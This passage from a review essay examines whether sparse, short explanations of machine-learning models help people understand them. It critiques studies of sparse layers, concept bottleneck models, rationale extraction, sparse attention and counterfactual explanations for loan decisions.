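Guessing would get about 50% of the film reviews right. A list of the top five units therefore almost completely explains the sparse review classifier, but it omits nearly everything the dense one relies on. However, explaining the sparse network does not explain the dense network it replaces.

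To test simulation, Wong and colleagues showed online workers five units, picked at random from those a layer used for some class. The workers saw each unit's weight and pictures of what activates it, but weren't told the class. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the class. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

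This is a large gain in comprehension, and workers could not have got it from knowing what the class looks like. But both groups saw five units, so the explanations were equally long. The gain may have come from showing workers more of the decision, since five units are about a fifth of what the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny part of what the dense layer uses. The sparse layer may also choose units that are easier to recognise. For the class "quill", its units seemed to respond to feathery textures and to the glass bottle in the background. The experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

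Sparse layers also helped the researchers find a mistake in a classifier of toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the word clouds for units that counted *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments that scored just above the threshold of 0.5 pushed them just below it. However, the researchers were experts looking for faults, and they did not measure whether other people would have found the same problem.

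### Units with names

A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit is supposed to detect one named concept, such as "a red head". The model predicts the class from a weighted sum of those units. In early versions, people had to label the concepts in the training images. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the units are trained with guidance from a second model that scores how well a text matches an image. Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts. They cite Wong and colleagues as evidence that sparse layers are more interpretable, and use the elastic net to keep 25 to 35 concepts per class.

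They then asked online workers which of two explanations of the same correct prediction was more reasonable. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most, without showing how much each contributed. The explanations of ordinary networks also used named concepts, with names that an automatic method had given to the units after training. Three workers judged each of 350 images in each of three comparisons, for a total of 3,150 judgments.

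| Sparse concept model compared with | Preferred the sparse concept model | After excluding inconsistent workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, dense last layer | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary network, sparse last layer | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| Concept model, dense last layer | Little difference | Little difference |

Participants found the explanations more plausible when the model had learned units to fit the concept names. Sparsity made little difference to plausibility for either kind of network, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this is because dense and sparse models often have similar top five concepts for an image. Those five often account for 60–70% of the sparse model's decision but only a few per cent of the dense model's, and participants had no way of knowing this.

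This convincingly explains why the study could have missed a benefit of sparsity, since people have little reason to prefer either of two lists that contain nearly the same names and nothing else. A count of how often the lists overlapped would strengthen the explanation. The explanation also doesn't show that people would have preferred the sparse model if they had known how much of the decision each list covered. A follow-up could test that by printing the percentage under each list.

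The result is compatible with Wong's because people used the five items differently in the two tasks. To predict which photograph a model will favour, a person needs the units that determine the answer, and five units from a dense layer may leave most of them out. A person judging whether an explanation is reasonable can compare the names with the picture. About 80% of the reasons workers gave included "more relevant to the image", while only around 30% included "more informative". The two studies also chose their items differently. Oikarinen and colleagues listed the concepts that contributed most to one prediction, so even the dense model's list named things it had detected in that image. Wong's workers saw a random selection of the units used for a whole class.

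### How many concepts people can use

In both of those studies, the sparse model changed but the display stayed at five items. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, varied the number of concepts people had to work through. Their explanations were weighted sums, and one explanation of why a model labelled a photograph "bedroom" had 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table.

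The 125 participants, recruited online, each worked on ten photographs. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. They marked whether each concept was in the photograph, and the software used their answers to update the scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

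| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy at predicting the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | Not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants took more time on longer lists and missed more of the concepts in them. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept in the short list and 1.4 in the long one, so they may have become less careful. But accuracy at predicting the model's output hardly changed. For the concept groups, the prediction was whichever class scored highest given the participants' answers, so the software did all the arithmetic. That may be why extra concepts did less harm here than extra coefficients did in the flat-price experiments.

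The weights may also have helped keep predictions accurate. In the bedroom explanation, 14 of the 37 concepts have weights of 0.3 or less. Overlooking a flower changes the score by only 0.1, far less than missing the bed would. A reader can therefore miss a growing share of a list without making many more wrong predictions, as long as most of the missed concepts have low weights.

In a separate question, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing a bar chart of how often each would match the model's prediction. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper limit, beyond which explanations become much less useful in practice.

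The evidence for a limit of exactly 32 concepts is thin. No participant tried to use a longer list, and predictions with 32 concepts were about as accurate as with 8. The limit therefore rests mainly on which length people said they preferred, and they had no options between 32 and 64. Their choices also depended on how much accuracy they would give up. One participant preferred 16 because longer explanations added little, and a different bar chart could have led to a different answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than laypeople.

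The study is a better argument against using as many concepts as some methods do. One common set has 1,197 labelled concepts, and checking them all at 1.4 seconds each would take almost half an hour per photograph.

### From a survey answer to a design target

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses these figures to evaluate a new method. The method erases concepts from a classifier's internal representation of an image to find the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve the prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. An appendix cites Ramaswamy and colleagues for a "strict upper bound" of 32 concepts and for the highest accuracy at 8. It then reports that most of the new explanations contain 8 or fewer concepts, a range it describes as "optimal for human accuracy".

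The original experiment doesn't support calling a number of concepts "optimal". Accuracy at predicting the model was only 1.2 percentage points higher with 8 concepts than with 32, while the standard deviations within the groups were over 20 points. The advantage in recognising concepts was about 15 points, but spotting a lamp in a photograph is not the same as understanding a classifier. The prediction task also had no group with fewer than 8 concepts, so it could not have identified the best number. It used weighted sums with an interactive score, not the minimal sets that the new method produces.

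Short explanations of this kind also have an advantage that doesn't depend on the limits of human memory. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more of the images than larger sets did, so an analyst could cover most of a model's behaviour with a few of them. But an explanation can be short and widely applicable without being sensible. For satellite images that one model correctly identified as annual crops, the five most widely applicable explanations included the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". A language model, not human readers, judged which concepts were relevant.

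### Few concepts, but the wrong ones

A short explanation can also depend on the researcher's arbitrary choice of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using a different collection each time and an L1 penalty to favour few concepts. The main concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but were a plaything and a road with the other. Counting concepts would not reveal that the second explanation is a poor guide to what the classifier detects.

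*Clarity* proposes a score that penalises this kind of failure in concept bottleneck models. Sparsity here is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image. Precision is the share of active concepts that human annotators had marked as present, and accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. The score is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

A harmonic mean is pulled towards its lowest component, so a model that uses very few concepts still scores low if those concepts are wrong. The table compares two models on photographs of birds, each annotated for 312 attributes such as wing colour.

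| Model | Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free concept model | 0.962 | 0.169 | 70.1% | 0.354 |
| Best model trained on the annotations | 0.966 | 0.538 | 77.5% | 0.717 |

The models are almost equally sparse, with about 12 active concepts per bird in the label-free model and 11 in the other, so a user could read either list in a few seconds. But only about two of the label-free model's concepts are correct, compared with about six of the other's. The label-free model can still classify well because a unit labelled "red bill" may respond to something else that helps to identify the species. The explanation then reports the unit's weight accurately under the wrong name.

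The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free method, which was designed for large, automatically generated sets of concepts. *Clarity* used the 312 bird attributes instead so that it could check the concepts. The low precision therefore shows that sparsity can hide wrong concepts, but doesn't show how often this happens when the method is used normally.

The trust ratings in *Clarity* came from 50 people who each saw the active concepts for 30 images and rated how likely the model was to be right. Average trust correlated at 0.97 with the Clarity score, 0.94 with precision alone, and 0.63 with sparsity. Leaving sparsity out of the score did not lower its correlation with trust. Each data point in these correlations is a whole model, and the p-values imply that there were only eight, so the figures could easily change with a few more.

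People's trust in a model correlated negatively with its accuracy (−0.47), though with so few models this could be chance. Participants apparently trusted a model when its concepts fitted the bird, much as Oikarinen's workers preferred concepts that fitted the picture. Precision measures that fit, but it requires labels for the concepts in each image, which few datasets have.

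## Short text extracts as explanations of a classifier

A text classifier takes words as input, which people can read without a list of concepts. An explanation can therefore be a piece of the text, called a rationale. If a model predicts that a reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look, the rationale might be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

### Training one network to select and another to predict

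That example comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, who trained two networks together. The first, called the generator, takes the whole review and selects some of its words. The second, called the encoder, receives only those words and predicts the rating. The networks never see an example of a good rationale. They learn from the ratings alone, by minimising

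(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. The row of ones and zeros is called the mask.

The squared error is low only when the selected words are enough for a good prediction. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for each selected word, which keeps the extract short. The λ₂ term adds a penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. In the beer experiments, λ₂ was twice λ₁, so the penalty for six neighbouring words from the middle of a review was 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 10λ₁, while the penalty for six scattered words was 6λ₁ + 12λ₂ = 30λ₁. Filling a one-word gap between two phrases adds λ₁ but removes 2λ₂, so a slightly longer extract can have a lower penalty.

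For ratings of a beer's look, the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that annotators had marked as about look. For smell, it selected 7%, or about ten words of an average review, and 95% of those came from sentences marked as about smell. The extracts were therefore on topic, but Lei and colleagues did not test whether they helped people understand the model. They write that they "will assume that a short selection is interpretable".

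Researchers still make this assumption. Sun cites people's limited capacity as a reason to score explanations by entropy. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) scores the conciseness of explanations of hate-speech classifiers by entropy and by the Gini index, which is high when a few words have most of the importance. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) requires both compactness and comprehensiveness, meaning that nobody could infer the label from the words left out. These two requirements can conflict, since a comprehensive extract has to be long if a reviewer complains about a film in every paragraph.

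### Dropping the "not"

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a short extract that reverses the meaning of the text. A model limited to 20% of a film review kept "life-affirming" but dropped the "not" in front of it. It correctly predicted that the review was positive, but its evidence was a phrase that the review had negated.

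Lei's objective can lead to this mistake. Selecting a neighbouring "not" adds only λ₁ to the penalty, because it creates no new switches. But if the correct answer is "positive", the "not" also makes the encoder's prediction worse, so the generator can lower the objective by leaving it out. Since the generator sees the whole review, it could work out the overall verdict first and then select any word that signals it. The extract would then accurately show which words the encoder used, but not why the generator chose them.

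Extracts can also make the classifier less accurate. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, trained a model to select about 40% of the sentences in a film review and classify the review from those. It scored 84.0 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for a model that used the full text. A model that used only passages marked by people scored 97.0, so the first model's lower score was due to its choice of sentences rather than the small number it used.

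The model misclassified, for example, a review of *Babe: Pig in the City* that praised the original *Babe* before explaining why the sequel was painful to watch. It relied on sentences containing praise and predicted a positive review. Someone who read only those sentences might well make the same mistake, and would therefore predict the model's output correctly.

The loss of accuracy can be small. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained the extractor and the classifier separately. They scored each word's importance with a model that used the full text, kept the top 30% of each film review, and trained a new classifier on the extracts. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that used the full text. They acknowledge that it is hard to explain why their method selects a particular passage.

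### Reading 10% to 50% of a review

Shen and colleagues tested the assumption about length directly. They built an extractor that keeps a set share of the text and trained versions for 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. They then took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed people only the extracts, with ellipses in place of the other words. People guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Other people saw random words from the same reviews, with the same total length and about the same number of fragments.

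Each assignment contained five reviews, one at each length. No worker saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece one together from several extracts. In all, 110 workers completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments.

At 10% of the text's length, people guessed the model's label correctly 61% of the time from its extracts and 63% of the time from random words. Each figure rests on roughly 585 judgments, so the margin of error for the difference is about 6 percentage points. The shortest extracts were no better than random words, but the study doesn't show that they were worse. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.02), but that test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

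The table shows the share of negative and positive reviews that people labelled correctly at the other lengths.

| Share of text shown | Negative, extract | Negative, random | Positive, extract | Positive, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| 30% | 76% | 61% | 78% | 78% |
| 40% | 76% | 63% | 85% | 79% |
| 50% | 78% | 63% | 84% | 84% |

Averaged across positive and negative reviews, people's accuracy with the extracts was 69% at 20% of the text, 77% at 30%, and about 81% at both 40% and 50%. Most of the advantage over random words came from negative reviews. People may have tended to answer "positive" when they had little information, which would make random words look adequate for positive reviews.

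Shen and colleagues contrast the levelling-off near 40% of the text with earlier systems, which typically kept 10–30%. They overstate the contrast a little, since Paranjape's system kept about 40% of the sentences in film reviews. People also gained only about 4 percentage points when extracts grew from 30% to 40%. The results are good evidence against extracts of 10% or 20%, but much weaker evidence against 30%.

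More text might help any reader, whatever the quality of the explanation. The comparison with random words partly controls for this. The extracts' advantage over random words was 2 points at 20% of the text, 7 or 8 at 30%, 9 or 10 at 40%, and 7 or 8 at 50%, so the longer extracts did contain better-chosen words. But this advantage can't identify the best length, because it must be zero at 100%, when both groups would see the whole review. Reading time also matters, but the study didn't measure it. By Jain's count, reviews in this collection average 728 words, so a 40% extract is about 290 words long.

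The study also used only one set of reviews and one extractor. It trained a separate model for each extract length, so the 10% extracts may have been poor partly because that model was worse at selecting words. Because the model classified every review correctly, anyone who judged a review correctly also predicted the model's output correctly. An experiment needs reviews that the model got wrong to separate predicting the model from judging the review.

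### Five well-chosen words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) included such reviews in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*. They recruited 800 online workers and showed them the 5 to 40 most important words in a text, according to seven methods of scoring importance. Workers chose a label or answered "I don't know". The table gives the number of film reviews, out of 100, for which the most common answer among five workers was the true label.

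| Words shown | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 81 | 87 | 80 | 87 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 37 | 60 | 52 | 67 |
| LIME | 30 | 28 | 47 | 48 | 44 |
| Random words | 25 | 42 | 41 | 55 | 54 |
| Integrated Gradients, model wrong | 21 | 44 | 31 | 38 | 30 |
| Random words, model wrong | 19 | 45 | 43 | 49 | 38 |

Five words from Integrated Gradients were enough for 74 reviews, while Shen's 10% extracts did no better than random words. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues cut the reviews to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), combined five people's answers, and let people decline to guess, which lowers the score for random words. Still, the five-word result clearly contradicts any general rule that extracts under 10% are too short. The choice of method mattered more than the number of words. With five words, the methods'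 scores ranged from 30 to 75 reviews, while Integrated Gradients gained only 13 reviews between 5 and 40 words.

The last two rows are better evidence about simulation. When the model was wrong, 20 words from Integrated Gradients led people to the true label for only 31 reviews, fewer than random words did. We would expect this if the words reflected the model's mistaken reasons. But some people may instead have answered "I don't know", and Lu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the model's output.

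Showing people more words sometimes misled them. In one negative review, people guessed the label correctly from 5 or 10 words but incorrectly from 20, 30 and 40, perhaps because the extra words included "well". Lu and colleagues call this a "flip". With Integrated Gradients, 28 of the 100 reviews flipped at least once, while for 20 others extra words only helped. Some flips are probably noise from small groups of voters, since randomly chosen words produced 42.

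When workers sorted news items into four topics after seeing only five words, Integrated Gradients beat random words by 79 to 46. When they saw 30 words, it won by only 79 to 77. News items in Jain's data average about 30 words, so 30 random words can be most of the item. A test of extract quality is therefore most informative when the extracts are short.

LIME estimates importance by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. It did badly with Lu's readers, but came first in earlier automated tests of whether the selected words alone preserve the model's confidence and whether removing them reduces it. This contrast suggests that faithfulness and usefulness to readers may diverge, though LIME did much better with people in another experiment. For *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 students judged 50 film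 reviews from ten words each. They were right 84% of the time with LIME and 90% with the paper's new method. Those figures exclude "neutral" answers, which made up 19% and 8% of the total. Counting these as failures lowers the scores to about 68% and 83%. The experiment did not compare either method with random words.

Some researchers use language models as the readers to avoid the cost of such experiments. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can answer without using the explanation. When they do, their answers can't show how long the explanation should be.

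### Phrases and highlights

Jain and colleagues kept the length of the extracts fixed and varied whether the words were consecutive. Three people read each extract from 100 film reviews, guessed the review's label and rated, from 1 to 5, how easy the text was to read.

| Extract | Correct label | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random words, scattered | 65% | 2.1 |
| Random words, one block | 84% | 3.8 |
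| Words selected by the model, scattered | 87% | 3.6 |
| Words selected by the model, one block | 92% | 3.9 |
| Passages marked by people | 99% | 3.8 |

Taking random words from one place instead of many raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, almost as much as selecting the best scattered words did (22 points). The gain was only 7 points for questions about a passage. These results support the λ₂ term in Lei's objective more than the λ₁ term, because the random and model-selected extracts were all about the same length. A random block also did nearly as well as the model's selection, so people's success at guessing a label is weak evidence of whether an extract explains the model.

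Highlighting the important words and leaving the rest of the text visible can avoid some of these problems, because a reader can then see the "not" in front of "life-affirming". Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested highlighting with people classifying research abstracts and product reviews. It reduced their effort but didn't make them more accurate, and poor highlights made them less accurate. Some people apparently relied on the highlights even though the full text was available.

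People may not like highlights much either. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a fake-review detector, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few valued it for a quick look. They suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why those words mattered. The explanation they wanted may therefore have been longer overall, even with fewer words highlighted.

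### Sparse attention

In Lei's design, the encoder cannot use a word that the generator leaves out. Attention, a common component of language models, does not guarantee this. It takes a weighted average of the model's internal representations, one for each word, with weights that sum to 1. Softmax, the usual formula for the weights, makes them all positive, while sparsemax sets many of them to exactly zero. For three words with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, and sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

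A word with no attention weight can still affect a classifier's output through its neighbours, because by the time the model applies attention, the representation at each position also contains information from other words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, used three text classification tasks to test whether words with no weight have no influence.

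They measured how widely the influence on each representation was spread over the words, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. For film reviews, one type of network scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, and another scored 0.76 and 0.72. Having few non-zero weights therefore did not mean that only a few words were influential. Sparser attention weights also agreed less with two other measures of each word's importance.

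They also report that greater sparsity spread importance over more of the input words. That claim is doubtful, because the correlations they list for it are negative, which would imply the opposite if a higher setting means sparser attention, as they define it. Their results do support the claim that importance remained widely spread at every setting. They mention a study by Treviso and Martins (2020) in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful, by a different measure. Neither finding shows whether people understood the model, since Meister's experiments had no human readers.

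### Better classifiers with more complex explanations

Rewarding simple explanations could also favour worse classifiers. *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop poster by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, applied Bhatt and colleagues' entropy measure to explanations of 24 versions of BERT, a language model, on four datasets. On every dataset, the best classifier's explanations had higher entropy than the worst classifier's. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations for sentences from film reviews, 0.71 and 0.58 for two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.30 for hate speech. The abstract of the workshop paper, *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, calls this a trade-off between performance and simplicity. But comparing the best classifier with the worst can't show that the complexity of the explanations was related to the accuracy.

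The poster's correlations are less consistent. For film reviews, entropy rose with the probability that a classifier gave to the label (average correlation 0.21), but on the other three datasets it fell (−0.20 to −0.30). Both results could be true, since a better classifier might use more words in general but fewer for its easiest cases.

For hate speech, explanations with lower entropy agreed better with the words annotators had marked. Many of these correlations remained, though weaker, when the researchers shuffled the annotators' marks, so part of the agreement may come from the explanations and the marks both being concentrated on a few words, even if the words are different. Explanations were also barely more complex for texts whose labels people disagreed about, so a reader who sees one highlighted word could think a contested case is clear.

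Sinha and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare pairs of explanations of film-review predictions. The annotators agreed closely on which explanation was simpler (correlations of 0.84 to 0.92), but much less on which was easier to make sense of (0.23 to 0.32). The explanation they found simpler was only slightly more likely to be the one they found easier to make sense of (0.27), or the one that emphasised the words they would have paid attention to (0.29). Low entropy matched their idea of simplicity much better than their idea of what made sense, though three people are too few to establish how strong these links are in general.

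## Counterfactual explanations that change few features

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have led to a different output, whereas a highlighted extract points to the part of the input that led to the model's actual output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who earns £30,000 and is told that the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

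There are usually many ways to change a refusal into an approval, so an algorithm has to choose among them. Most algorithms favour sparse explanations, which change few features.

### How the distance measure favours few changes

For a person x, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered person x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for the altered person, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between the two people. The algorithm raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance is a weighted L1 norm:

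d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance between a feature's values and their median. Dividing the change in each feature by its MAD puts pounds and years on one scale, and means that a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people.

Suppose a model scores loan applications by adding up points, and an applicant is 3 points short of approval. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and wants to repay the loan over three years.

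| Change | Size of one MAD | Points gained per MAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | £10,000 | 2 |
| Lower debt | £5,000 | 1.5 |
| Longer loan term | 2 years | 1 |

Under the L1 distance, changing any feature by one MAD adds the same amount to the total. The distance is therefore smallest when only income changes, because income gains the most points per MAD. Squared distance is smaller when the change is spread over several features, just as the squared penalty on the image classifier was smaller when weight was divided between units. The table compares two explanations that both gain exactly 3 points.

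| | Income only | Three changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | £45,000 | £34,000 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £8,000 |
| Loan term | 3 years | 5 years |
| Features changed | 1 | 3 |
| L1 distance | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Squared distance | 2.25 | 1.8 |

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With a squared distance, the answers changed every student's exam score and shifted their earlier grades by 0.1 or 0.2. With the L1 distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam scores were within a point of those from the squared distance, so sparsity removed only a minor detail here. Wachter and colleagues write that changing few variables makes an explanation much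 easier to communicate and comprehend, but they did not test this on readers.

### When the sparser explanation is worse advice

In the loan example, sparsity matters more. Few people can raise their income by half, while many could pay off £4,000 of debt and accept a longer loan. The income-only explanation also describes a less likely person, because it changes nothing else, and someone who earns 50% more has probably changed jobs. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing income and career together to keep the altered person realistic, and they warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful.

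An explanation nobody can act on may still be useful for contesting a decision. For two of the five law students, the L1 explanation required a higher exam score and a change of race from black to white. No student could follow that advice, but it shows that the model's predictions depend on race. Restricting the algorithm to explanations that leave race unchanged would make the advice more practical but hide that dependence.

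Counting changed features also ignores how large the changes are, so a raise of £1 and a raise of £15,000 both count as one change. *NICE* (2021), which presents an algorithm that builds counterfactuals from real examples, favours sparse ones but acknowledges the criticism that sparsity is a very rough measure of distance. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) defends changing few features even when the total change is larger, arguing that people can reasonably focus on only a few features at once. That may be right for someone reading the explanation, but an applicant acting on it would have to make the larger change.

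### The evidence for one, two or three changes

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods of generating counterfactuals. Researchers had tested only 21% of them on users, and only 7% in a study that compared methods. Keane and colleagues found that researchers generally agreed that good counterfactuals are sparse, but based this mostly on intuition, "sometimes with a hand-wave to psychological research" on topics such as the limits of memory. Few researchers specified how many changes a sparse counterfactual should make, and their numbers ranged from one or two to between 8 and 30.

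The user studies that Keane and colleagues cite as showing a general benefit of counterfactuals all used explanations that changed one feature, so we can't learn from them whether one change is better than three. A group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests, varying the median number of changes over a series of studies. Keane and colleagues report that people rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one, but they do not give the ratings or the size of the difference.

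Förster, Klier and colleagues asked 164 participants to evaluate explanations generated by several existing methods, and concluded that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive (*Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, 2020). In *Fostering Human Agency* (2020), they proposed a process for designing explanations around their users and tried it in a realistic setting. They then built an algorithm designed to produce coherent explanations (*Capturing Users' Reality*, 2021). People found its explanations coherent and suitable for explaining the situation.

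This emphasis on coherence suggests that people may have preferred a second or third change because it made the altered person more believable, as a new job does for a large raise. Different algorithms also tend to change different features, so people may have been responding to which features changed rather than how many. The ratings are good evidence against assuming that one change is best. But they measure which explanations people preferred, not which ones they could use, and they don't establish that two or three changes is the right number.

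Keane and colleagues nevertheless propose counting any explanation with up to three changes as good, as a rough benchmark until better evidence exists. By that standard, a method that always changed one feature would get a perfect score, even though people in the Ulm studies liked one-feature explanations less.

Researchers still treat sparsity as a measure of understanding. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) scores the "understandability" of altered images by

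(√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1),

where d is the number of values in a network's internal description of the image, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to those values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if only one value changes and 0 if all change equally. Doubling every change leaves it the same, so a drastic edit can score as well as a subtle one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares types of counterfactual partly by size, citing a general human preference for short explanations. As the psychology experiments showed, that preference depends on the kind of problem.

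### Short explanations from large models

Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University argues that sparsity should apply to each decision instead of the whole model. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) of a decision by comparing the person it affects with a reference point, such as an average person who got the opposite outcome. The main version, SEV⁻, is the smallest number of features that must change to their reference values to reverse the decision.

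In the loan example, suppose the average approved applicant earns £48,000, owes £6,000 and has a five-year loan. Moving income to £48,000 gains 3.6 points, which is enough, so the SEV⁻ is 1. Moving both debt and loan term gains only 2.8 points. Adding another 20 features to the model would leave the SEV⁻ at 1 if the applicant were still 3 points short. But the income in the explanation is £3,000 higher than the model requires, because a feature has to move all the way to its reference value.

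A second version, SEV⁺, starts from the reference person and counts how many of the applicant's values are needed to produce the refusal. The two counts can differ. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants over $10,000, while the reference person has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a smaller loan. The model predicts high risk if the loan is over $10,000, or if the person both rents and has only a high-school education. The large loan alone would make the reference person high-risk, so the SEV⁺ is 1. To be predicted low-risk, the applicant would need a smaller loan and either a mortgage or a bachelor's degree, so the SEV⁻ is 2.

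The group's case is that people care about decisions made about them and often never see the model. A limit on the whole model's features is then stricter than it needs to be. On a set of German credit data with 20 features, four standard models had an average SEV⁻ between 1.29 and 1.74, although three of them could use all the features. On census data, the researchers also trained a logistic regression model with a penalty on SEV⁺:

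| Penalty used in training | Weights equal to zero | Average SEV⁺ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| L2 | Almost none | 2.30 |
| SEV⁺ | None | 1.00 |

The model with no zero weights had the shortest explanations, and its accuracy was about the same as the others'. This is convincing evidence that short explanations don't require a model with many zero weights. Other results are less impressive. On another set of credit data, a standard model's SEV⁻ averaged about 4. When the researchers forbade explanations that changed age or gender in a model of reoffending, 34% of the decisions had no explanation. Retraining reduced this to about 3% but lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%.

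A short explanation of one decision is also less useful for simulation. People in the flat-price experiments could predict the two-feature model because they had its whole formula. A refused applicant with an SEV explanation knows one way to reverse one decision but may not be able to predict the model's decision if they requested a different loan or had a different job.

Sun and colleagues compare their method, SEV, with DiCE, a popular generator of counterfactuals. In one example, a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend. According to DiCE, the prediction would reverse if the number of juvenile crimes rose from one to five. According to SEV, it would reverse if the number of prior crimes fell from two to one. Although each explanation changes only one feature, Sun and colleagues call DiCE's nonsensical. But the model does reverse its prediction when the number of juvenile crimes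 rises to five, so DiCE's explanation reveals a fault that an auditor would want to know about and that SEV's more plausible explanation does not show.

The researchers measured accuracy, the number of features and computing time, but did not test SEV on people. They cite experiments by Delaney and colleagues (2023), in which the counterfactuals people created looked like typical members of the other class rather than borderline cases. This supports using a typical reference point, but it doesn't support counting how many features move towards it.

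Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, acknowledge that a sparse explanation can be unrealistic. For example, it might tell a 21-year-old that a 15-year credit history would have secured a loan, which would mean having had credit at the age of six. They therefore also measure how far the features move (closeness) and how common the resulting profile is among people with the opposite outcome (credibility). One of their methods lets the reference point shift slightly, which can reduce the number of changes but make each one larger. For one applicant, it cut the changes from three to two, but the applicant's credit balance then had to fall from 117% of their limit to 9% instead of 22%, and a risk score had to rise from 69 to 78 instead of about 73. These comparisons rest on computed scores, not readers' judgements.

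### What applicants would accept

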